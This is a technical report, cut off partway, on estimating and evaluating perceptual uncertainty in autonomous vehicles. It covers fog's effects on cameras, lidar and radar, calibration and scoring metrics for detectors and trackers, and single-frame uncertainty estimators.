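# Reliable perceptual uncertainty from multi-sensor sequence models in autonomous systems

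## How autonomous systems perceive, and what uncertainty about perception is

An autonomous car, drone or robot acts on a description of its surroundings that its perception software builds from sensor data. The description is typically a list of objects with their positions and classes, updated several times a second and usually produced by a neural network. The network gives each object a confidence score, but the score can be high even when the object is misplaced, mislabelled or absent. Researchers studying perceptual uncertainty try to estimate how wrong a given output may be, well enough that the machine can use the estimate to decide when to slow down, stop or hand over control.

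### From the sensors to the brakes

Sensors deliver data in frames, each covering a moment that typically lasts a tenth of a second or less. Perception detects the objects in each frame. Tracking links detections across successive frames, so that a vehicle detected in two frames is treated as one vehicle with one speed. Planning then picks a path and a speed, and control converts these into steering, throttle and braking. *Uncertainty Modelling and Out-of-Domain Identification for Object Detection in Automated Driving* (Hammam, 2026) describes how errors travel down this chain. Because planning relies on perception's output, even a flawless planner can plan a path through an obstacle that perception missed.

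A car is travelling at 110 km/h on a motorway in patchy fog, with a stopped vehicle ahead in its lane. It covers 30.6 metres a second, or about 3 metres per frame. If the brakes need half a second to take hold and then slow the car at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a good surface, the car needs about 82 metres to stop. If the stopped vehicle first enters the object list at 50 metres, the car hits it at roughly 76 km/h.

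A sensor can perform poorly because a component is broken or because the conditions are too difficult for it. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) ties this distinction to two safety standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failing laser diode. ISO 21448 covers equipment that works as built but is not good enough for the conditions. Fog falls under ISO 21448, as does the poor visibility that led US regulators to investigate Tesla's driver-assistance software.

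### What each sensor measures, and what spoils it

A camera records brightness and colour in fine detail but does not measure distance. As Mustajbasic (2026) explains in *Learning-Based Sensor Fusion for 3D Scene Understanding in ADAS and AD*, depth disappears when the lens projects the scene onto a flat image, and software can only estimate it afterwards. Darkness, direct sun and fast motion all degrade the picture. For fog there is a standard formula, which Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, use to add fog to simulated driving scenes:

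I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

Here J is the brightness a pixel would have in clear air, A the brightness of the fog, d the distance to the object and β the density of the fog. As d grows, t shrinks towards zero and the pixel fades into grey. Meteorological visibility is the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast, which equals ln(20)/β. Fog with 50 metres of visibility has β = 0.06 per metre. At 82 metres, where the car in the example would have to start reacting, the stopped vehicle keeps about 0.7% of its contrast.

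Lidar sends out laser pulses and times the echoes, which gives accurate distances by day or night. But fog weakens the light on the way out and again on the way back, so the echo from range R weakens as e^(−2βR). In the densest fog that Panwar and colleagues simulated, with the same 50-metre visibility, almost no light returns from beyond 36 metres.

Fog droplets also return echoes. An ordinary lidar passes on only the two or three strongest echoes per ray, so a faint echo from a car behind a fog bank can be dropped before any perception model receives the data. Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, measured this loss by blowing machine-made fog between a lidar and parked vehicles. In their hardest recordings, where the fog cut object echoes to less than 40% of their clear-air strength, the object's echo was among the three strongest on only 34.9% of the rays aimed at it. Those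 vehicles stood 10 to 20 metres away. Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, tested an older generation of lidars in a fog chamber. With visibility below 40 metres, the sensors could detect even a highly reflective target only at distances well under 25 metres, which is too short for an emergency stop.

Radar ought to be the answer. Automotive radar works at around 77 GHz, and its 4-millimetre waves are so much longer than a fog droplet is wide that fog barely weakens them. It measures range, direction and, through the Doppler shift, how fast an object approaches or recedes. The data are sparse and noisy, and reflections off walls and barriers produce ghost objects. For a stopped vehicle, though, the awkward part is the Doppler reading. To a radar moving forward at speed v, anything stationary at angle θ from straight ahead has the radial velocity

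v_r ≈ −v·cos θ

and *RaMOD* (2026) points out that this holds for parked vehicles just as it does for buildings and guardrails. In the example, the stopped vehicle closes at 30.6 metres per second, and so does the sign gantry above it. Height would tell them apart, but *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) lists exactly this as a difficulty for radar: deciding whether the car can drive under a thing or will run into it.

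Carmakers' instructions warn that adaptive cruise control can miss or ignore stopped vehicles. Kia's *Limitations of Smart Cruise Control* lists stopped vehicles among the things the sensor cannot detect. For one older model, Volvo Cars' *Change of target and automatic braking with the Adaptive Cruise Control* warns that if the target changes from a moving vehicle to a stationary one at speeds above about 30 km/h, the system ignores the stationary vehicle and returns to the stored speed. Both systems rely on an attentive driver to brake in these cases, but an autonomous car has no such driver.

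Newer "4D" radars do measure height, but a lidar can still detect objects better in fog, even though fog does not affect radar. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (Peng, Tang et al., 2025) collects detection scores on K-Radar, a set of real drives in varied weather. A radar-only model scored 49.9% in normal weather and 52.8% in fog. One lidar model, PointPillars, fell from 52.3% to 42.2%, but a later one, VoxelNext, scored 71.8% in fog, far above the radar. Fog on real roads varies a great deal, and the fog in K-Radar was evidently not thick enough to blind a lidar.

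Causes also combine. *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (Williams, 2025) sorts them by whether they originate in the perceiving machine, the environment or the target. A smeared lens would be a cause in the machine, fog a cause in the environment, and a dark vehicle with no lights on a cause in the target.

### What comes out of the perception model

For the stopped vehicle, the model should produce a class score, a three-dimensional box and a track. The labels in *FogDrive* show the format that such models learn from. Each vehicle has a class (car, truck or larger car), the eight corners of a box in metres, and an identity number. With invented values, a model's output might be a passenger car with a score of 0.83, a box centred 62 metres ahead, and track 17 with a speed of zero. The 0.83 applies only to the class, so a model can be correct about the class and still be wrong about the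 position by ten metres.

Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, write the whole process as a function. At time t, perception F takes the current sensor reading z and the estimates y from the moment before, and returns an estimate x̂ of the true state x:

x̂_t = F(z_t, ŷ_(t−1))

A model whose output depends on past frames in this way is a sequence model. The error then gets a line of its own:

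x̂_t = x_t ⊕ δx_t, where δx_t ~ φ(z_t, y_(t−1))

The circled plus is ordinary addition for positions and the corresponding operation for rotations. The probability distribution of the error, φ, depends on the reading, so for the same model and vehicle it can be narrow in clear air and wide in fog. Estimating perceptual uncertainty means estimating φ, or a useful summary of it, without knowing x.

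If the model misses the vehicle altogether, the list contains no box for it. Uncertainty is attached only to boxes, so the missed vehicle has no uncertainty estimate either.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The lidar's reading of the distance to the stopped vehicle is uncertain because fog has weakened and smeared the echo. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) reports that range error grows as visibility falls and as the target gets farther away. More training data would not restore the lost light, so this is data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty.

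Suppose the engineers trained the camera model almost entirely on images from clear days. The foggy image may still show enough of the vehicle's outline to identify it, but the model has had few examples from which to learn what a vehicle looks like through fog. The resulting uncertainty is called model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, and more foggy training images would reduce it.

An experiment by Panwar and colleagues comes close to separating the effect of unfamiliar conditions from the effect of missing information. They scored camera detectors by mean average precision, a standard measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. A detector trained on clear images scored 0.692 on clear images and 0.272 in fog with 50 metres of visibility. The same detector design, trained on fog, scored 0.647 in that fog. Training on fog therefore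 recovered nearly nine tenths of the loss, which suggests that most of the loss came from unfamiliarity and only a little from missing information. The split is not exact, because the fog-trained detector scored 0.716 in moderate fog, so the clear-weather score of 0.692 is not an upper limit from which to measure the information lost to fog. The fog was also simulated and uniform. The most worrying result is that the clear-trained detector found only about a quarter of the vehicles present in the dense fog.

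Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use. Patchy fog is a difficult case because the shift can come and go within seconds. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) identifies fog density and the height of the sun as the weather parameters with the largest effect on detection, and describes a run in which the detector's confidence fluctuated over time. Hammam warns that a model may also assign a familiar class, with high certainty, to a kind of object that was absent from its training data. The ordinary confidence score is therefore least trustworthy when conditions or objects differ from those in training, which is when a planner most needs it.

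After a warning, the machine switches to a fallback, a safer behaviour that replaces the normal one. Hammam's examples include a lower speed, more distance to surrounding objects and escalation to human supervision. Fallbacks also carry risks. A car that brakes hard for no reason on a foggy motorway may get hit from behind.

### Two words with two meanings

"Multimodal" can describe a system with several kinds of sensor (modalities) or a probability distribution with several peaks. The lidar ray in fog could produce such a distribution, with one peak at the fog bank 20 metres away and another at the vehicle behind it. From here on, "multimodal" refers only to sensors.

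"Calibration" has two meanings in this field. Mustajbasic uses it for the geometric adjustment of sensors to one another, while Hammam uses it for the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often the model is right. This report uses the second meaning: of all the statements a calibrated model makes with 90% confidence, 90% are true. Quantifying how far a model departs from this agreement requires formal measures. This report calls the geometric and timing adjustment of sensors "sensor alignment". Calibration and sensor alignment can fail independently. For example, a camera knocked one degree out of line puts the stopped vehicle about a metre to the side at 60 metres, and the confidence score need not change.

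### Robots that predict their own failures

The idea that a robot should anticipate its own perception failures dates back at least to the 2000s. In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) gave an early demonstration that included a real safety action. They flew a small drone through dense forest, steering by a single camera. To collect training data, they added a stereo camera and treated its depth measurements as the truth. For each image, they could then calculate what share of the candidate flight paths the single-camera system had correctly classified as safe or colliding.

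A neural network with two branches, one for still frames and one for the motion between frames, learned from these examples the features of images that led to poor sorting. A second, simpler model turned the features into a failure score between 0 and 1. Above 0.5, the drone broke off its plan and made short sideways movements for three seconds. The researchers chose this manoeuvre because fast rotation and bad exposure disrupted the vision system, so moving sideways without turning also gave the camera a better chance of taking usable pictures next.

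The method computed the failure score from the input alone, so it could in principle work alongside any vision system. A score of 0.6 could start an evasive manoeuvre, but it was too crude to show which obstacle was in doubt or by how many metres.

Since then the aim has widened from predicting failure to predicting the whole distribution of errors. Rabiee and Biswas have robots learn to predict this distribution without human labelling, by checking redundant sensor data for consistency. Perception networks have also begun to produce uncertainty estimates themselves. In Hammam's design, one output layer supplies class probabilities, an uncertainty value and a score for unfamiliar objects.

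The car in the fog needs such an estimate early. Under the same braking assumptions as before, a car that can detect a stopped vehicle only from 50 metres must already have slowed to about 83 km/h when the vehicle comes into range, or to 56 km/h if the range is 25 metres. The car therefore has to slow down while its object list is still empty, because of what it might be failing to detect. The system must produce a number that tracks how far its perception can currently be trusted, and it must do so soon enough for a safety action to depend on that number, while the car covers 3 metres of road per frame.

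## What makes an uncertainty estimate reliable, and how that is measured

A monitor is a component that checks perception while the system runs and raises an alarm when the output looks unsafe to rely on. Suppose that a car's perception fails on 2% of frames, that all of these failures happen in fog, and that a tenth of the drive is foggy. A monitor that reports a 2% risk of failure on every frame is perfectly calibrated, because its reports match the observed frequency exactly. But it is useless for deciding when to slow down, because its estimate never changes. A monitor that reports 20% in fog and 0% in clear air is also calibrated, and a planner can use its reports to slow the car in fog.

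The fog monitor is better at discrimination, which means ranking wrong outputs above right ones by their estimated chance of failure. A monitor can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated. If a programming error divided all of the fog monitor's estimates by ten, the ranking would stay the same, but the monitor would report a 2% chance of failure where perception fails 20% of the time.

Estimates should also be sharp, with intervals no wider than the errors require. An interval that places a stopped vehicle between 10 and 150 metres away may well contain the true distance 90% of the time, but it is too wide for any planner to decide when to brake. Sharpness alone does not make an estimate reliable, because an interval two centimetres wide is sharp even if the vehicle is outside it.

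A reliable uncertainty score must also be timely. If a score rises two seconds after the car enters a fog bank and stays high until the car leaves, it ranks nearly all the foggy frames correctly, but at 110 km/h the car travels 61 metres into the fog before the score rises.

### How often the stated confidence is right

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts outputs into bins by stated confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of outputs that were right:

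ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and n is the total. Accuracy assumes a fixed set of items to classify, but the number of boxes a detector reports varies between frames. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) introduced a detection version, D-ECE, which replaces accuracy with precision, the share of reported boxes that match a real object. Most evaluations count a match when the intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, is at least 0.5.

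A predicted box can count as a match even if it fits the object poorly. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, therefore proposed a location-aware error, LaECE, which compares confidence with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the matched boxes. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, adapted both measures to driving. They count a box as a match if its centre lies within 2 metres of a real object's centre. A matched box whose centre is d metres off has a location quality of 1 − d/2, and a false box has a quality of 0. Their LaECE compares confidence with the average quality of all boxes in the bin.

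Ten invented boxes show the difference:

| Stated confidence | Boxes | Matched | Distance errors of the matches | Precision | Average location quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 m | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 3 | 1.0 m each | 0.6 | 0.3 |

D-ECE = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15

LaECE = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20

The boxes with a confidence of 0.4 are underconfident under D-ECE and overconfident under LaECE. LaECE is also ambiguous in a way that matters for braking, because an average quality of 0.5 can mean either that every box marks a real object but is one metre off, or that half the boxes are exact and the other half are false detections.

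### Error bars on a box

For positions, the model states a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate. Dividing the actual error by σ gives a standardised residual, r = (y − μ)/σ. If the errors follow the stated normal distribution, 90% of residuals lie between −1.645 and 1.645, and every other coverage level p has its own limit. The miscalibration area (MCA) adds up the gaps between stated and observed coverage over all levels:

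MCA = ∫₀¹ |observed coverage(p) − p| dp

If a model predicts σ = 1 metre but its errors have a standard deviation of 2 metres, its 90% intervals contain the true position only 59% of the time, and its 50% intervals only 26%. The miscalibration area is then about 0.20, where 0.5 is the worst possible value.

Because the area pools all boxes, intervals that are too wide for some boxes can offset intervals that are too narrow for others. *Parametric and Multivariate Uncertainty Calibration for Regression and Object Detection* (Küppers, Schneider and Haselhoff, 2022) describes a stricter requirement called variance calibration. Among all boxes with the same predicted variance, the average squared error should equal that variance. Evaluators measure departures from this requirement by binning the boxes by predicted variance and comparing that variance with the average squared error in each bin.

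One kind of measure can improve while the other worsens. When Küppers and colleagues rescaled the variances of one detector on COCO, a standard photograph dataset, the average gap between stated variance and squared error fell from 553 to 84 squared pixels, but the coverage-based error rose from 0.115 to 0.167. This was probably because the detector's errors had heavy tails. A few very large errors dominate the variance, and a normal distribution wide enough to account for them is too wide for the rest. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) reports that measures of this kind frequently conflict and typically need at least 500 to 1,000 samples to give meaningful results.

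### Scoring rules that reward honesty

A useless forecast can get a perfect ECE, as the constant 2% monitor does. Strictly proper scoring rules avoid this problem. *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski, 2026) explains that the expected score under such a rule is best only if the stated distribution is the true one. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of failure and y is 1 if perception failed and 0 otherwise. The log score is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both scores.

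| Monitor | ECE | Brier score | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% on every frame | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.098 | 0.50 |
| 20% in fog, 0% in clear air | 0 | 0.0160 | 0.050 | 0.96 |
| 2% in fog, 0% in clear air | 0.018 | 0.0192 | 0.080 | 0.96 |

Both rules rank the calibrated fog monitor first. The Brier scores are close together because failures are rare, so even a bad forecast is nearly right on most frames. The log score separates the monitors better, but a single failure in clear air would make it infinite for both fog monitors, because they assigned failure there a probability of exactly zero. The same failure would hardly change the Brier score.

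For a position, q becomes the probability density at the true location. With a normal distribution in three dimensions, error e and stated covariance Σ (the matrix version of a variance), the log score is

½ (eᵀΣ⁻¹e + ln det Σ) + (3/2) ln 2π

The term eᵀΣ⁻¹e grows when the error is large relative to the stated uncertainty, and ln det Σ grows when the stated uncertainty is wide. Rønning and colleagues give a one-dimensional example of a robot that is 2 cm off on every scan. A stated variance of 4 cm², which matches the squared error, scores 2.1, while a stated variance of 4 mm² scores 49. Root mean square error, the usual accuracy measure, is 2 cm in both cases.

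### Rankings and alarms

The last column of the table gives the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it is the same for both fog monitors.

A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as the least trusted outputs are discarded. It plots the error rate of the remaining outputs against coverage, which here means the share of outputs kept, not the share of true values inside an interval. With either fog monitor, the error rate is zero up to 90% coverage and rises to 2% when all frames are kept, while with the constant monitor it is 2% throughout.

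Some studies instead set one cut-off for "certain" and another for "accurate", and count how often the two agree. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) uses such a measure, accuracy versus uncertainty, and warns that a well-behaved model need not score high on it. Of the two calibrated monitors, for example, the useless constant one scores higher. If any risk above 10% counts as uncertain, the constant monitor is always certain and agrees with the facts on 98% of frames. The fog monitor agrees on only 92%, because most foggy frames turn out fine.

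Evaluators need to merge neighbouring alarm frames into events and count false alarms per hour, because drivers and passengers experience a run of alarm frames as a single alarm. A false-alarm rate that looks low per frame can still mean frequent interventions. At ten frames a second, an hour contains 36,000 frames, so a rate of 0.1% per frame can mean 36 needless interventions an hour, or fewer if the false alarms come in runs.

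Detection delay is the time from the start of a perception failure to the alarm. Frame-by-frame measures such as ECE, the Brier score and AUROC do not capture it, because their values would stay the same if the frames of a recording were shuffled. For example, if the uncertainty score stays at its normal level for the first two seconds of a 20-second failure and then rises above that of every healthy frame, AUROC is 0.95, but a car at 110 km/h travels 61 metres without a warning. Average delay should be reported with the share of missed failures, because a failure that never raises an alarm has no delay to average.

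### The consistency test for trackers

Trackers had a calibration test of their own long before neural networks. Most use a Kalman filter, which predicts where an object will be, corrects the prediction with the next reading and keeps a running covariance P for its own error. The normalised estimation error squared, or NEES, divides the squared error by the stated variance, in matrix form:

NEES = eᵀP⁻¹e

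If the stated variances are right, each dimension contributes 1 on average to the normalised estimation error squared (NEES), so the average NEES equals the number of dimensions. Suppose a tracker states a standard deviation of 0.5 metres both along and across the road, and its errors are 1 metre and 0.5 metres. The NEES is (1/0.5)² + (0.5/0.5)² = 5, against an expected 2. One frame is too little evidence, so the test averages over many. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) gives the acceptance range: for N independent errors, N times the average NEES follows a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom are N times the number of dimensions. With 100 independent errors in two dimensions, the average should fall between 1.63 and 2.41 in 95% of tests. An average above this range indicates overconfidence, and one below it indicates intervals that are too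 wide. *ModTrack* (2026) applies the test to a multi-sensor tracker and finds that the tracker's intervals are slightly wide.

Few trackers seem to pass this test. Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram (2026), in *CANMOT*, ran it on trackers for nuScenes, a large public set of urban drives recorded with cameras, lidar and radar. The expected value was 9. One version of their own tracker had a tracking accuracy of 73.5% and averaged 20.4 on the test. Another had an accuracy of 73.8% but averaged 2,092, which means it was far more overconfident. Osterburg and colleagues had tuned all of the second version's noise settings for accuracy, whereas the first kept measurement variances computed from real detector errors. Even the first version exceeded its 95% limit on about a quarter of samples instead of 5%, and none of the trackers passed. A tracker can therefore estimate a car's position well and still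 give unreliable error bars, which a leaderboard of tracking accuracy will not show.

Rønning and colleagues found less reliable uncertainty estimates in programs that estimate a vehicle's own motion from lidar. One program was typically within 9 cm of the true position, yet its stated 90% region contained that position on almost no scans. Across four such programs and 67 recordings, the stated covariances were too small by factors of a hundred to ten million.

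NEES requires the true position, which a car on the road does not have. The related normalised innovation squared (NIS) compares each new reading with the tracker's prediction of it, so it works without ground truth. The two can be used together, as in *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026), where a drone tracker's NEES averaged 23.29 against an expected 4. But trackers usually discard readings far from the prediction, and these would have raised the average NIS. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that the ordinary test is not valid for the remaining readings.

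Another test that needs no ground truth compares two estimators with each other. In an example from Rønning and colleagues, two estimates differ by 2 cm, with reported variances of 1 mm² and 4 mm². The squared difference divided by the summed variance is 80, whereas this ratio would average 1 for independent estimators whose reported variances are correct. At least one estimator is therefore overconfident. Agreement between two estimators doesn't show that either is reliable, because both can share the same error.

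An average NEES can also be ideal when the estimated variances are wrong, because their errors can cancel. Suppose the true variance is 1 in both directions, and the tracker's estimates are 0.6 along the road and 3 across it. The average NEES is 1/0.6 + 1/3 = 2, the ideal value for two dimensions, but the tracker is overconfident along the road, which is the direction that matters for braking.

All of these tests look more conclusive than they are when run on successive frames, because an error in one frame usually persists in the next. Rønning and colleagues give an example of 1,000 scans with a correlation of 0.99 between neighbours. The 95% interval for the average score is thirteen times as wide when it accounts for this correlation as when it treats the scans as independent, so the 1,000 scans carry about as much information as six independent ones. Resampling whole stretches of a recording,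 rather than single frames, corrects for this.

### Averages that hide the fog

Say 90% of frames are clear and the detector's outputs there are 93% correct. The other 10% are foggy, with 63% correct. The detector states 90% confidence throughout. Overall accuracy is

0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.63 = 0.90

so the ECE is zero. In clear air the detector is underconfident by 3 points, which does no harm. In fog it is overconfident by 27 points, and 37% of its outputs are wrong where it states 10%. For a car that has just entered a fog bank, the perfect overall score is irrelevant.

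Evaluating each condition separately exposes the problem only if the results are not then averaged. Weighting the two gaps by each condition's share of frames gives 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 27 = 5.4 points, which looks like a mild fault.

Pooling across scenes, classes and object sizes causes the same problem. Detectors find many more boxes in a crowded street than on an empty road, so crowded scenes dominate any average over boxes. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) measured this bias in infrared images taken from drones. Cars also outnumber bicycles, so they have more influence on the average. How two detectors compare can depend on object size too. *Beyond Classification* (2023) compared two detectors with similar calibration errors on small objects and found that one was clearly better calibrated on medium-sized objects, although both detected those equally well.

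Splitting the data into more groups leaves fewer examples in each. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* uses 20 bins when it sorts boxes by confidence alone. When it also sorts by position, width and height, it drops to five bins per dimension, which still makes 5⁵ = 3,125 cells. Splitting by fog, night and rain as well would multiply that number again, and the conditions in which failures matter most tend to have the fewest examples.

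### Bins, cut-offs and missing boxes

Until 2024, most studies of detector calibration reported D-ECE beside average precision, a standard accuracy measure. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) showed that this practice had produced wrong conclusions. Researchers computed D-ECE only on boxes with a confidence above 0.30, but average precision on the 100 highest-scoring boxes per image, so the two numbers described different sets of detections. The ranking of methods also depended on the confidence cut-off. Cal-DETR, a leading method, had the lowest D-ECE at 0.30, but a far simpler correction beat it at every other cut-off tested. In another comparison, the detector that ranked worst at 0.30 ranked best at 0.70.

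Their second objection was that D-ECE ignores where the box is. It is lowest when every matched box has a confidence of 1 and every false box has a confidence of 0, however loosely the matched boxes fit. When they adjusted a detector's scores specifically for D-ECE, its D-ECE improved from 12.8% to 0.9%, but its LaECE worsened from 13.2% to 16.3%.

The measured calibration error also depends on the number of bins. Wide bins can hide miscalibration because overconfident and underconfident boxes cancel. Narrow bins can overstate it because a bin with a single box always shows a gap between confidence and accuracy. If a detector is right on exactly 90% of the boxes to which it gives a confidence of 0.9, and each box has its own bin, the measured error averages 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 despite perfect calibration.

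The matching rule can also distort the result for distant objects, which cover few pixels. Zhang and Su calculate the effect of placing a predicted box two pixels off horizontally and one vertically. The IoU is still 0.87 for a box of 32 by 96 pixels but 0.30 for one of 4 by 12, so the usual 0.5 cut-off counts the smaller box as wrong. A rule based on distance in metres avoids this problem, but with a 2-metre limit it counts a vehicle placed 1.9 metres to the side as correct. On a motorway, an error of that size can confuse the car's own lane with the next.

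The most serious gap in D-ECE and LaECE is that neither counts missed objects, because these have no box. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) noted early on that evaluating only true and false detections leaves out the model's predictions of background. Kuzucu and colleagues therefore report a separate accuracy measure that combines misses, false boxes and poor fit. One of the strongest detectors they tested still missed 22.7% of objects after recalibration.

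A planner could use the probability that the road ahead is empty, for example when approaching fog. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tried to derive this probability from the confidence scores of two ordinary detectors, and for test regions of one fixed size the calibration error was 0.99, almost the maximum. A correction fitted to regions of that size reduced the error to 0.002, but on regions of other sizes the error was about as high as before the correction. Detectors do not output a probability of empty space, and rescaling their confidence scores does not produce one.

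### The 2026 nuScenes benchmark

Beemelmanns and colleagues addressed several of these criticisms in a benchmark on nuScenes, built alongside a method for correcting a detector's stated uncertainty. The benchmark reports D-ECE and LaECE with 25 bins, and the miscalibration area for position, size and orientation. It also includes a chi-square test, similar to NEES, which checks whether the errors in all three position coordinates together fit the stated covariance. It averages results over twelve confidence cut-offs, from 0.05 to 0.60, instead of using just one. It computes each measure per class before averaging, so that cars do not outweigh bicycles. The researchers fit any correction on 40% of the validation data and test on the remaining 60%, then repeat the test on data with ten kinds of artificial sensor corruption at three levels of severity.

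Before any correction, the two detectors in the study came out as follows:

| Detector | D-ECE, normal data | LaECE, normal data | D-ECE, corrupted data | LaECE, corrupted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 8.6% | 27.2% | 13.0% | 29.1% |
| Lidar | 15.5% | 17.4% | 22.5% | 21.6% |

The camera detector is better calibrated than the lidar detector by D-ECE, but worse by LaECE. One would expect this, because only lidar measures distance. The camera detector's confidence indicates fairly well whether an object is present, but poorly whether the box is in the right place. The LaECE ranking is probably more relevant to deciding when a car should brake.

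The benchmark is a clear improvement on reporting D-ECE at a single cut-off, but some of the old faults remain. The miscalibration area still covers only matched boxes. The class average gives rare classes, whose estimates are noisier, the same weight as cars. The corrupted-data figures pool ten corruptions and three severities into one number, so a detector could be dangerously overconfident under one of them and still look acceptable. Every measure also ignores the order of the frames, so a detector whose uncertainty rises two seconds too late scores the same as one whose uncertainty rises two seconds early, provided both have the same numbers of right and wrong boxes at each confidence level.

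## Estimating uncertainty from one sensor at one moment

Engineers can estimate uncertainty for a single frame by training the network to output an estimate alongside its bounding boxes, or by deriving one from the network's behaviour, for example from how much its output changes over repeated runs. The methods differ in computing time and in whether they capture data uncertainty, model uncertainty or a mixture.

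### A variance output

The cheapest estimator is an extra output. For each coordinate of a box, the network outputs a variance σ² as well as a position μ. Engineers train both on labelled frams with known true positions y, using the loss

L = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

This is the log score for a normal distribution without its constant. The first term grows when the error is large relative to σ, and the second grows with σ itself. For an error of 1 metre, the loss depends on the stated σ as follows:

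| Stated σ | Error term | Width term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 2.00 | −0.69 | 1.31 |
| 1 m | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 m | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

The loss is lowest when σ equals the actual error, and halving σ from that value raises the loss more than doubling it. The network cannot compute its error on a particular frame, so it learns the typical squared error on training frames with similar features. If faint, distant vehicles produced large errors in training, it outputs a large σ for them. This σ represents data uncertainty, and estimating it takes one pass and a few extra numbers per box.

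The gradient of the loss with respect to the predicted position μ is (μ − y)/σ², so the same error produces a gradient only a quarter as large at σ = 2 metres as at σ = 1 metre. On difficult frames, training can therefore reduce the loss by raising σ instead of improving the position.

A network trained only on clear days has not learned from errors made in fog, so its σ in fog is an extrapolation. On nuScenes, Beemelmanns and colleagues found that calibration worsened only modestly under sensor corruption. The miscalibration area for position rose from 4.4% to 5.1% for their camera detector and from 4.7% to 6.4% for their lidar detector. They also tried a simpler rule that made the variance a linear function of distance, fitted for each class on held-out data. For the camera, this rule was better calibrated than the network's own variances on normal data (2.4%) but worse on corrupted data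 (7.4%). The learned variance apparently responds to the state of the image, which a rule based on distance cannot do.

### Dropout and ensembles

Model uncertainty requires a different approach, because a single trained network does not show what other networks the same training could have produced. The usual solution is to compare the predictions of several versions of the network. These should agree on inputs like those that were common in training, but may disagree where examples were scarce, because training did little to constrain them there.

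Dropout can produce such versions from a single trained network. During training, it switches off a random share of the network's internal units for each example, which makes the network less dependent on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and process the same frame several times, with different units switched off each time. A deep ensemble instead uses separately trained networks, each with different random starting weights.

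For M versions with class probabilities p_m and average p̄, the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + disagreement, with H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

The average entropy represents data uncertainty and the disagreement represents model uncertainty. Take two networks that each estimate the probability that the grey shape in the fog is a vehicle:

| Probabilities | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
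|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

The averaged probability is 0.5 in both cases, so an ordinary confidence score would not distinguish them. Position uncertainty splits in the same way. The total variance is the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted positions. If two networks place the vehicle at 60 and 64 metres, each with σ = 1 metre, the total variance is 1 + 4 = 5 m², and the combined σ is 2.2 metres. *Von Mises Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (2026) applies this principle to radar with an ensemble of complete networks, each of which outputs its own data uncertainty.

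All of this assumes that, with enough data, the versions will agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) spell out this assumption in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* But five networks trained on the same clear-weather images might all classify the grey shape as road, and their disagreement would then be zero.

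Even when an ensemble does react to unfamiliar inputs, it may react too weakly. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on Japanese characters. Its uncertainty separated the two well, with an AUROC of 0.98, but it was still far too sure that the characters were digits. Its class probabilities had a Brier score of 0.61 against an even spread over the ten digits, where 0 is ideal and complete certainty in one digit scores 0.90.

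### Two driving benchmarks that disagree

A detector produces a separate list of boxes on each pass. Software has to work out which boxes belong to the same object before it can measure their spread, and this matching step matters a great deal.

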